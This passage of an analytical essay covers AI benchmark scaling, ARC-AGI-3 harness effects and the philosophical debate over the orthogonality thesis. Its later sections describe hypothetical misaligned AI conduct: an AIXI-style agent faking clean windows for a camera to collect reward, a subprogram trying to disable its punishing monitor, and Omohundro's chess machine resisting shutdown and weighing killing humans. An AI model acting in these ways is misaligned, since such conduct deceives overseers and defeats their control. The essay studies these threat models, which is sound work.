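The index can't show that ability forms a single scale, because its formula assumes one. Ho and colleagues say they made this assumption for simplicity, and acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. A better test of the assumption is how closely the formula reproduces the scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. It was less accurate where developers had different priorities. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involved images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

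The straight line also depends on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The research organisation METR uses another measure, the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven every year. The same progress is a straight line on one graph and an ever steeper curve on the other, so we can't tell from the line's shape whether intelligence itself is growing steadily.

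### Why a test score can jump

Some individual tests show much more sudden gains. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the successors to Chollet's puzzles, moved from still puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to simple turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games.

The table lists models' positions on Epoch's index alongside their official ARC-AGI-3 scores. The scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and Strands Agents, a software project for building AI agents.

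| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.16% |

Claude Opus 5 scored less than 3 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the index, and Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap. But its ARC-AGI-3 score was 70 times as high.

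A sharp rise like this doesn't require a sudden change in ability. A swimmer who gets slightly better every week will go from failing a 100-metre test to passing it in a single week. Epoch's formula gives the same pattern. Take a test with a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 2, and a model whose ability grows by one unit at a time:

| Ability | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
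| Score | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The score hardly moves at first, shoots up in the middle, and then has almost no room left to rise.

Tests made up of long tasks tend to have steep slopes, because one mistake can spoil the rest of the task. If a game takes 20 correct decisions in a row, a player who gets each one right 90% of the time will finish it about 12% of the time. At 99%, that rises to about 82%. ARC Prize also noticed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern within each game. A leading model that has worked out the rules usually needs about as many moves as a person.

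However, the smooth explanation could still be wrong. The formula can match any jump if its slope is steep enough. And if models had crossed a threshold in learning unfamiliar games, the change would barely show in an index that averages dozens of benchmarks, most of which test something else.

### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so its memory depends on the harness, the software that runs it and sends it information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two of them. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations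 so that it could go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much reasoning Astra should do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As The Next Web points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With no reasoning, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The run at maximum effort also cost less with the adapter, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

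Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large rise. In July OpenAI had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). So a graph that mixes harnesses would show a leap caused partly by the harness rather than the model.

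The adapter may give a fairer comparison between Astra and people than the Standard harness does. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a few moves ago, while Astra with the Standard harness is more like a player who forgets her earlier thoughts and has to rely on her notes. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues might also count the adapter among the workarounds that make a model look more general than it is.

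How much a score reveals about a model's intelligence depends on what the harness contributes. A harness can serve as a notebook for what the model learns or as a book of solutions that someone else worked out. The Decoder reported that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness was closer to a book of solutions, so on Chollet's definition the high score is little evidence of the model's intelligence. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public games. Those scores are harder to interpret because the developers reported them themselves and anyone can study the public games in advance.

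In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra make its own tools by writing and running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra learned the rules by playing and turned them into programs. It first wrote one to find routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people in its study had no such help.

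This fits the mathematical results showing that a fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete when given external memory. Astra needed more memory than its notes provided, though these short games didn't require unlimited memory. The universality view naturally applies to the whole system, since a processor without memory can't run much. Someone with the degree view can measure either the model or the whole system, but has to say which, because the choice here changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort.

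### Evidence that could separate the views

A general factor is compatible with universality. If someone timed fifty old and new computers on spreadsheets, photo editing and games, the newer ones would be faster at almost everything. A factor analysis of the times would show one strong general factor, even though the machines are equally universal apart from their memory limits. The same could be true of language models.

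A general factor doesn't refute LeCun either, because all the benchmarks consist of tasks that people chose. They don't measure how models would do on the vast range of functions he has in mind. They can show whether models are narrow among tasks that people care about, but that evidence is mixed, with strong correlations overall and some striking gaps.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual kind of task that was absent from their training, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. If they did, that would favour one deep ability over many separate ones. This is hard to test because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on. A result from Haznitrama and colleagues hints at a gap between abstract puzzles and ordinary benchmarks. Models' scores on picture puzzles about abstract patterns had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on ordinary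 benchmarks, but 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2. The second figure is suggestive at best because it rests on only six models.

The best evidence for a threshold would be a model that improved sharply on many unrelated tests at once and then did well on new kinds of test as soon as they appeared. Astra hasn't yet met that standard. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is considering what its next tests should measure, including open-ended innovation. The case for a threshold will be stronger, at least for learning unfamiliar tasks, if leading models do well on those tests from the start. If they start near zero and have to improve again, their success at ARC-AGI-3 will look more like one skill among many.

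## From running any program to pursuing any goal

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can reach a goal once it has worked out what the goal is. It doesn't show what the system would pursue outside the games. The universality view seems to imply that a general AI can have any goal, because a universal computer can run any program.

A universal computer has no goal of its own, and any goal is part of the program it runs. For example, the same laptop can run a chess program that plays to win or one that plays to lose.

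The inference from running any program to pursuing any goal needs a further premise, that for each goal there is a program that pursues it capably. If there is no such program for some goal, no computer can run one. In the same way, a printer can print any text, but it can't print a correct proof that 7 is even, because there isn't one. The premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and universality doesn't establish it.

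The premise covers the whole range of possible programs. It doesn't require that each AI could pursue every goal, just as a shop can have a key for every lock without having one key that opens them all.

### Skill at finding means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, including skill at prediction and planning. These skills can serve very different goals. For example, someone who knows how to get forty people across London by noon can use that knowledge for a wedding or a bank robbery.

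Bostrom thinks people expect intelligent minds to want familiar things because all the minds they know are so alike. Even people as different as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains that would look nearly identical. An alien would also have evolved, so it would probably care about food or injury. But an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI's goals will be human ones. It doesn't show that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, because even a vast range of minds might not include them all.

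One objection is that a very intelligent being would discover what is good, and that this knowledge would change what it wants. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Knowing that the bakery closes at five won't make someone go there unless they want bread. Hume's view supports Bostrom's position, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire that outweighs them, or it might be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

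Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would book an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it. If "rational" means having sensible ends, the orthogonality thesis isn't about rationality. This narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but Bostrom has therefore not shown that an agent with every kind of understanding could have any goal.

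### One planner with two objectives

The free choice of goals is easiest to see in a program that plans by search. Suppose the program has to choose between two moves. Move A lets the opponent choose between a score of 3 and a score of 5, while move B always leads to a score of 2. The program picks the move with the highest score, assuming that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for it. Then someone reverses the sign of every score and changes nothing else in the program.

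| | Original scores | Worst case | Reversed scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 or 5 | 3 | −3 or −5 | −5 |
| Move B | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Planner's choice | | **A** | | **B** |

With the original scores, the planner chooses A, because 3 is higher than 2. With the reversed scores, it chooses B, because −2 is higher than −5. It uses the same code and reasons equally well both times, but with the reversed scores its goal is to lose.

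Stuart Armstrong (2013) argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of agents built around a separate utility function, because designers can replace that function with any other. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace.

The swap is easy here because the planner recalculates each move's value from the possible scores, whereas a program that had stored only its conclusions would have more trouble. Suppose move B could lead to 2 or 6. With the original scores, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. With the signs reversed, the worst case is −5 for A and −6 for B, so the planner should choose A again. But a program that had stored only the values 3 and 2 would reverse them to −3 and −2 and wrongly choose B. It would have to search or learn again to play well for the new goal.

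Real systems often combine the two approaches. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes how AlphaGo searched through possible moves and used neural networks to estimate how likely they were to win. The same search method would work if the goal were to lose at Go, but the networks would need retraining.

### AIXI and its slot for a reward

AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, takes this kind of planning to its limit. Unlike the planner above, which is given the rules of its game, AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of its environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of the model, assumes only that the environment follows computable probabilities.

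At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, given what it has done. It then rates each action it could take next:

**Value of an action = sum over all programs that fit the past of 2^(−length in bits) × the future reward that the program predicts**

AIXI takes the action with the highest value. (The prediction assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions in the same way.)

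Suppose AIXI is in a room with two levers, and only two programs fit what it has seen. One is 3 bits long and predicts £1 for pulling the left lever and nothing for the right. The other is 5 bits long and predicts £10 for the right lever and nothing for the left. The left lever is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, and the right one is worth 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125, so AIXI pulls the right lever. If nothing comes out, that rules out the 5-bit program, and AIXI tries the left lever next.

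A universal Turing machine runs all the candidate programs, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) attributes AIXI's ability to handle any computable environment to this machine. So universality explains what AIXI can learn about the world. A different part of the formula, the reward, sets the goal, and an experimenter could reward AIXI for anything, such as pulling levers, winning at chess or cleaning windows.

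According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI starts out uncertain about both its environment and its reward, and learns about them from experience. Another agent may earn more reward in a particular environment, but none can expect more on average across all environments when simpler ones count for more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI a more direct goal by replacing the reward with a utility function that rates the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

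This is good evidence that a single method of choosing actions can serve a huge range of goals. But an agent can want a reward without wanting what the reward is for. If an experimenter rewards AIXI for clean windows, it wants the reward, and would be equally satisfied to get it by covering the experimenter's camera with a photograph of clean windows. Armstrong says that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, but he sets aside the difficulties of measuring it. A utility function over observations has a similar problem, because the agent still cares about what it perceives. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), which also rates sequences of perceptions, says that doing so may be its most philosophically questionable assumption.

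AIXI also isn't a program, because no computer can calculate its choices exactly. Some of the candidate programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. "One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence" described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess about the best action and would eventually settle on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI as usually defined isn't limit-computable. It becomes so if the agent will accept an action within a small margin of the best and the definition of future reward changes slightly.

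So a universal computer can't run AIXI, even though it can run any program. The premise requires a capable program for each goal, and AIXI is only an ideal that such programs might approach.

### Armstrong's route to real machines

Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones in three steps, starting with an argument that capable agents with almost any goal could exist. Simplified versions of AIXI can run on a computer and accept any reward signal, but they need impractical amounts of computing power. So he imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources, which could not exist in our world, designing a smaller agent that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, a capable agent with that goal is possible.

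He argues that anyone who denies this has to believe that the designer would fail despite its unlimited resources, and that a wealthy human society couldn't achieve the goal however much it wanted to. The point about human societies is more persuasive, because people have organised themselves to do very odd things, such as building pyramids for the dead. The imaginary designer adds less to the argument, since someone who thinks no capable agent could have the goal will expect the designer to fail.

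In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with an enormous variety of goals. They could start with any goal a human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. They could also turn instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to his head will file papers or walk dogs if the gunman tells him to, and the threat doesn't make him any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the roles of gunman and victim in one program. A simple part would measure progress towards a goal and punish failure, and an intelligent part would work hard to avoid the punishment.

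The intelligent part of this program wouldn't want the goal for its own sake and might look for a way to disable the other part. Armstrong attributes the goal to the whole system because he defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that definition, the program has the goal for as long as the threat works.

The third step extends the argument to superhuman AI. Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. If engineers attached it to a human-level AI with some goal, the AI could ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. The two together would form a superintelligent system with that goal. So if a superintelligent system couldn't have certain goals, he argues, nobody could build an Oracle.

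The Oracle argument makes it hard to believe that good predictions are useful for only a few goals. But the human-level AI still has to think of the options. An Oracle could tell a chemist whether a molecule would cure malaria, but it wouldn't help much if she never thought to ask about the right molecule. The combined system might therefore be much less capable than a superintelligence that had the goal itself. An Oracle with aims of its own might also slant its answers.

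Armstrong says he could be wrong about superintelligence in two ways. All the superintelligences people could build might end up with one of a few goals, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because builders who wanted a different goal would try to prevent it. He concedes that his argument is weaker against the second. He also says that he hasn't proved the thesis for AIs we could build, only made it more likely.

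### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong writes, "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." One exception is a goal too complex for the agent to use. An agent can't act intelligently on a goal if describing it takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking what it is takes twenty years each time. Bostrom makes the same exception for simple agents, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

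Another exception is a goal that penalises intelligence. Bostrom points out that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also doubts that such an agent would ever have become intelligent. The same applies to goals that penalise intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who prefer unintelligent machines.

An agent can pursue a goal that is impossible to achieve. For example, it could try to disprove a basic rule of logic by looking for contradictions, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

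Most utility functions can't be written as programs, so some goals have no program. This is because utility functions outnumber programs, just as the real numbers do. Nearly all the goals without a program are patternless, like the functions that LeCun says a brain can't represent, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to pursue one.

A few simple goals also cause trouble, such as wanting a lighthouse lamp to burn for ever. As "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI" points out, a program that finishes can look at only a finite part of an infinite history. It could report failure on the night the lamp went out, but never success. The designer could instead use a similar goal that a program can calculate to any precision, such as half a point if the lamp burns on the first night, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on.

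*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of a goal that is easy to define but has no best strategy. An agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*, so it is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent can always get a larger reward by waiting another step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. To exclude such cases, utility functions have to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. An agent that would accept a reward of 0.99 could do without this condition.

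Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible can leave a plan without a finite expected value if each extra paperclip is worth the same and there is no upper limit. Suppose an agent thinks that a plan has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 paperclips, a 1/4 chance of producing 4, a 1/8 chance of producing 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number, so the sum is infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that a similar problem affects any agent that, like AIXI, gives some probability to every computable possibility. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

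A designer can set that limit by making *n* paperclips worth *n*/(*n* + 1), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. The agent would still prefer more paperclips to fewer, but it would be less willing to gamble on a huge number. These technical limits therefore rule out few of the goals that people hope for or fear, though they sometimes change the details.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The arguments for orthogonality support the modest claim that high intelligence could go with almost any goal, so we can't assume that an intelligent machine will be kind. They don't show how likely each goal is. Yet people sometimes treat them as support for two bolder claims: that the AIs people actually build have a substantial chance of being harmful, and that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival.

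The word "orthogonal" encourages this confusion because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that all of them are about equally likely, but his arguments are only about what is possible.

To estimate how likely an AI is to have a particular goal, we need to know how real AIs get their goals. Suppose that 10 out of a million possible goals are safe. If an AI got its goal at random, the chance of a safe one would be 1 in 100,000. But developers prefer some goals to others, and if they managed to instil the ones they wanted, the chance of a safe goal could be 90% with the same million possibilities. Pessimists reply that a slightly wrong goal could be as disastrous as a very wrong one, because very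 few goals match human values closely enough to be safe. Optimists think that more goals would be safe, or that developers would notice and correct their mistakes. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which of them is right.

Intelligence and goals might also go together for reasons unrelated to developers' wishes. If the easiest way to build a general AI is to copy a human brain, the copy may come with human motives. Perhaps a machine can't learn to understand people well without developing some concern for them. Nobody knows whether either is true.

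Bostrom noted in 2012 that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He also thought an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human values. This second claim assumes that some goals are more likely than others. He suggested predicting an AI's goals from what its designers want and how competent they are or, if they copied a human brain, from that person's goals.

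*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes the thesis to claim only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. This doesn't show that the system would seek power, so the argument also needs the premise that power is useful for most possible final goals. Even with that premise, the paper suggests only that we shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing an AI, that it won't seek power.

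### Goals that training has to instil

Someone can load a new program into a universal computer, but a universal learner has to acquire its goals through training. A new learner has no concept of a paperclip, so its designer can't simply tell it to make paperclips. She has to start with a crude signal that it can already use, and hope that training leads it to learn the concept and care about paperclips. Human evolution was similar. Our ancestors couldn't have the goal of leaving many descendants before they understood what descendants were, but they could inherit simpler drives, such as hunger and lust.

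In principle, training might still produce any goal, but some goals would be much harder to instil than others. Making paperclips sounds like a simple goal because English has a word for paperclips. For a learner without that concept, "learn as much as possible" or "keep as many options open as possible" might be simpler, because a designer could define it using the learner's own predictions and actions. What counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the goal, as it does for the weights in Legg and Hutter's score. Bostrom may therefore be right that simple goals are easier to build in, even if paperclips are a poor example. A machine that cared only about keeping its options open could still be dangerous.

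In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He thinks they need those values to recognise what is relevant. Without them, a system would face the frame problem, in which any real-world action has too many possible consequences for a physical computer to examine them all. A person making tea ignores irrelevant possibilities, such as the kettle affecting a neighbour's piano.

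Heylighen is right that an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant. Relevance depends partly on the goal, but people with opposite goals often find the same facts relevant. A burglar and a security guard both notice an open window. A system could learn from human writing which facts usually matter and use that knowledge for a purpose the writers would hate. Heylighen also says that language models take their goals from users' prompts. If so, the same model can help a charity with its accounts and help a fraudster, which looks like evidence that the same intelligence can serve different goals.

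### Whether the goal is in the program

Bennett questions whether a goal belongs to a program. He divides a system into software, the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and the environment, which includes the people who decide whether the system has succeeded. Changing the hardware or the environment can change the outcome even if the software stays the same.

A thermostat's program, for example, switches on an output whenever the room is below 20°C. If an electrician connects the output to a heater, the system keeps the room at about 20°C. If she connects it to an air conditioner instead, a cold room keeps getting colder. Nobody could tell from the program alone whether the system would warm the room or chill it.

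Bennett calls the idea of a software mind separate from its body "computational dualism". The name refers to Descartes, who thought mind and body interacted through the brain's pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. He argues that having a particular body already implies certain goals, and he treats body, environment and goals together as a task. He compares systems by the tasks they can complete, without separating intelligence from goals. He notes that Legg and Hutter's definition does separate them, and so assumes the orthogonality thesis.

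Bennett's objection shows that "the goal belongs to the program" is too simple. But defenders of the thesis can restate it as the claim that, for each goal, some combination of program, body and environment pursues it capably. The thermostat example partly supports this version, since the electrician changed what the system did without changing its program. A program that could learn would also depend less on its wiring. After a few attempts, it would detect that the output made the room colder and search for another way to warm it.

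A system's body makes some goals more realistic than others. A system that can act only through a share-trading account is more likely to become good at making money than at pruning roses. This is a reason to consider the whole system when we predict what an AI will do.

### Values that shift as intelligence grows

Even if every combination of goal and intelligence is possible, a system's values may tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, as Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She starts from a distinction made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Strong orthogonality adds that the only difficulty in having an intelligent agent pursue a given goal is working out how to achieve it.

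Yudkowsky supports this with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble figuring out how to make many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either. Taylor largely accepts the story, but notes that it works by giving people a strange belief (that aliens will pay) instead of a strange desire.

She rejects both strong orthogonality and diagonality, her name for the opposite view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but different agents don't all end up with the same ones.

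One of her arguments concerns consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea will pay a penny to swap a cup of tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get the tea back. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice the problem and fix its preferences, while very simple agents don't have the computing power to keep theirs fully consistent. So more intelligent agents are likely to have more consistent preferences. This is a good argument against complete independence, but it limits only the form of an agent's preferences, since a perfectly consistent agent could still put tea, coffee or cocoa first.

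Another argument is that agents express their values in terms of what they think exists. Suppose a fisherman wants above all to please the spirit of the river, then learns that it doesn't exist. He might decide to look after the river itself, keep up the old ceremonies for his neighbours' sake, or lose interest altogether. His old goal doesn't determine which of these would be faithful to it. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to go through such changes too, and thinks even "paperclip" may seem an unnatural category to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. She knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old values into a new picture of the world. But many goals would probably survive well enough, just as physicists still want chairs to sit on after learning that chairs are mostly empty space.

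Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and rates getting soaked at −10, while Ben thinks there is a 40% chance and rates it at −5. Each expects to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so if both rate carrying it at −1, they both take it. An observer couldn't tell from that choice whether they differ in their beliefs or their values. Taylor reasons that if beliefs change with intelligence, and differences in beliefs or values can produce the same behaviour, then values probably aren't independent of intelligence. She considers this weaker than her argument from consistency, because some part of an agent's values might stay fixed while its beliefs changed.

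Taylor's last main piece of evidence is Logical Induction, a method for estimating the probability of mathematical statements. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, and the market sets the probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so their probabilities can settle at different levels, much as agents can have different goals. But those probabilities still change over time to fit other beliefs, and she finds no separate value-like part of this model that stays unchanged as it reasons. But this is a model of mathematical belief, and an agent's goals need not behave the same way.

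Taylor guesses very roughly that values are only 3 degrees away from complete convergence, but admits it is unclear what question she is answering with this number. Her arguments are stronger against strong orthogonality than against weak orthogonality, though she thinks the weak thesis is in some doubt too. In a comment on her post, Wei Dai pointed out that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are acceptable to us, giving AI the right values seems as important as ever.

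*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It accepts the paperclip maximiser as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but objects to the assumption that a mind capable of open-ended reflection would keep such a crude goal.

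## Would a general intelligence revise its goals?

A paperclip maximiser might be possible but short-lived. If any mind clever enough to be dangerous would eventually question whether making paperclips was worthwhile, it could then give up that goal. People sometimes do this. A man who has spent twenty years trying to get rich may one day wonder why he wanted to, and stop.

For a machine to change for the better in this way, it must be able to think about its final goal, the thinking must change the goal, and the new goal must be an improvement. Each of these can happen without the next. A monk may reflect on his vows every day without changing them, and a peaceful student may think hard about politics and become a terrorist.

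### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
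3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each is read in the right way, but they object that "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and such a machine might well be too clever for us to control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, since a chess program can get better at winning without ever evaluating whether to play.

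An argument fails if a word changes its meaning halfway through. For example, banks lend money and a river has banks, but it doesn't follow that riverbanks lend money.

Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis would apply only to the instrumental part, not to general intelligence as a whole. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows the streets could drive to any address in the city, but she may still refuse to drive a gang to a robbery.

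The obvious way to fix the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to do nothing but count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. We hold people responsible for their actions partly because they can respond to moral reasons, and a mind far better than ours in virtually every domain should be able to respond to them too.

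### The soldier and the general

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon doubt that this kind of intelligence is enough to put a machine beyond human control, and they compare a foot soldier with a general to explain why. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive. He works inside one "frame", their term for the set of things that matter to a problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, so he moves between many frames and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war.

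AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it is no threat because it evaluates only what happens on the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that also reasons about the world outside the game. Told to play as well as possible, it works out that it needs computing power and electricity, that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would be the safest course. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer has stepped outside the frame of chess, as an adult does when she lets a small child win because she sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. They ask why a machine that can work out that power stations matter to its chess couldn't also work out that some things matter more than chess.

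The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. The general gives up a battle to win the war, so she is still choosing means to an end she hasn't questioned. The adult may care more about the child's happiness than about the game. Both examples show that an intelligent agent can drop a lesser goal for a larger one, which a paperclip maximiser could also do.

To press the point, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. They list fourteen thoughts, four of which the usual argument for existential risk seems to allow it and ten of which it seems to rule out. These are some of them:

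| Thoughts AlphaGo+++ is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I'll rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| I can't win if I'm turned off | I am responsible for my actions |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |

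They see no principled reason to draw the line there. They suggest that kinds of intelligence may form a continuum, from following a fixed goal to considering goals without limit. They doubt that any intelligence on this continuum would be general enough to be dangerous but too narrow to consider ethics.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be "accessible" in two senses. A machine may be able only to consider whether the thought is true, or also to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider every thought on the list, since people can. But part of being intelligent is not believing false things, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

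On this view, AlphaGo+++ may reject some of the moral thoughts because it is intelligent. One of the fourteen thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the machine's own utility, which depends only on winning at Go, then killing all humans without changing the number of wins has zero utility, and the machine would be right to reject the statement.

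This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but only for statements we can read as being about the machine's own goal. Stabbing someone hurts them whatever the machine wants, so the answer doesn't cover that fact. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence would know facts of this kind but doubts that it would care about them.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which an intelligent machine might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but not do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with what we know about people.

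Häggström agrees that two of these can be ruled out. A machine that couldn't reflect on goals wouldn't be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. And a machine can't have a new goal without acting on it, because a machine's goal means whatever it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. People do it more than other animals, so perhaps a more intelligent being would do it more still, but this may depend on the machine's design. He mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead to revision.

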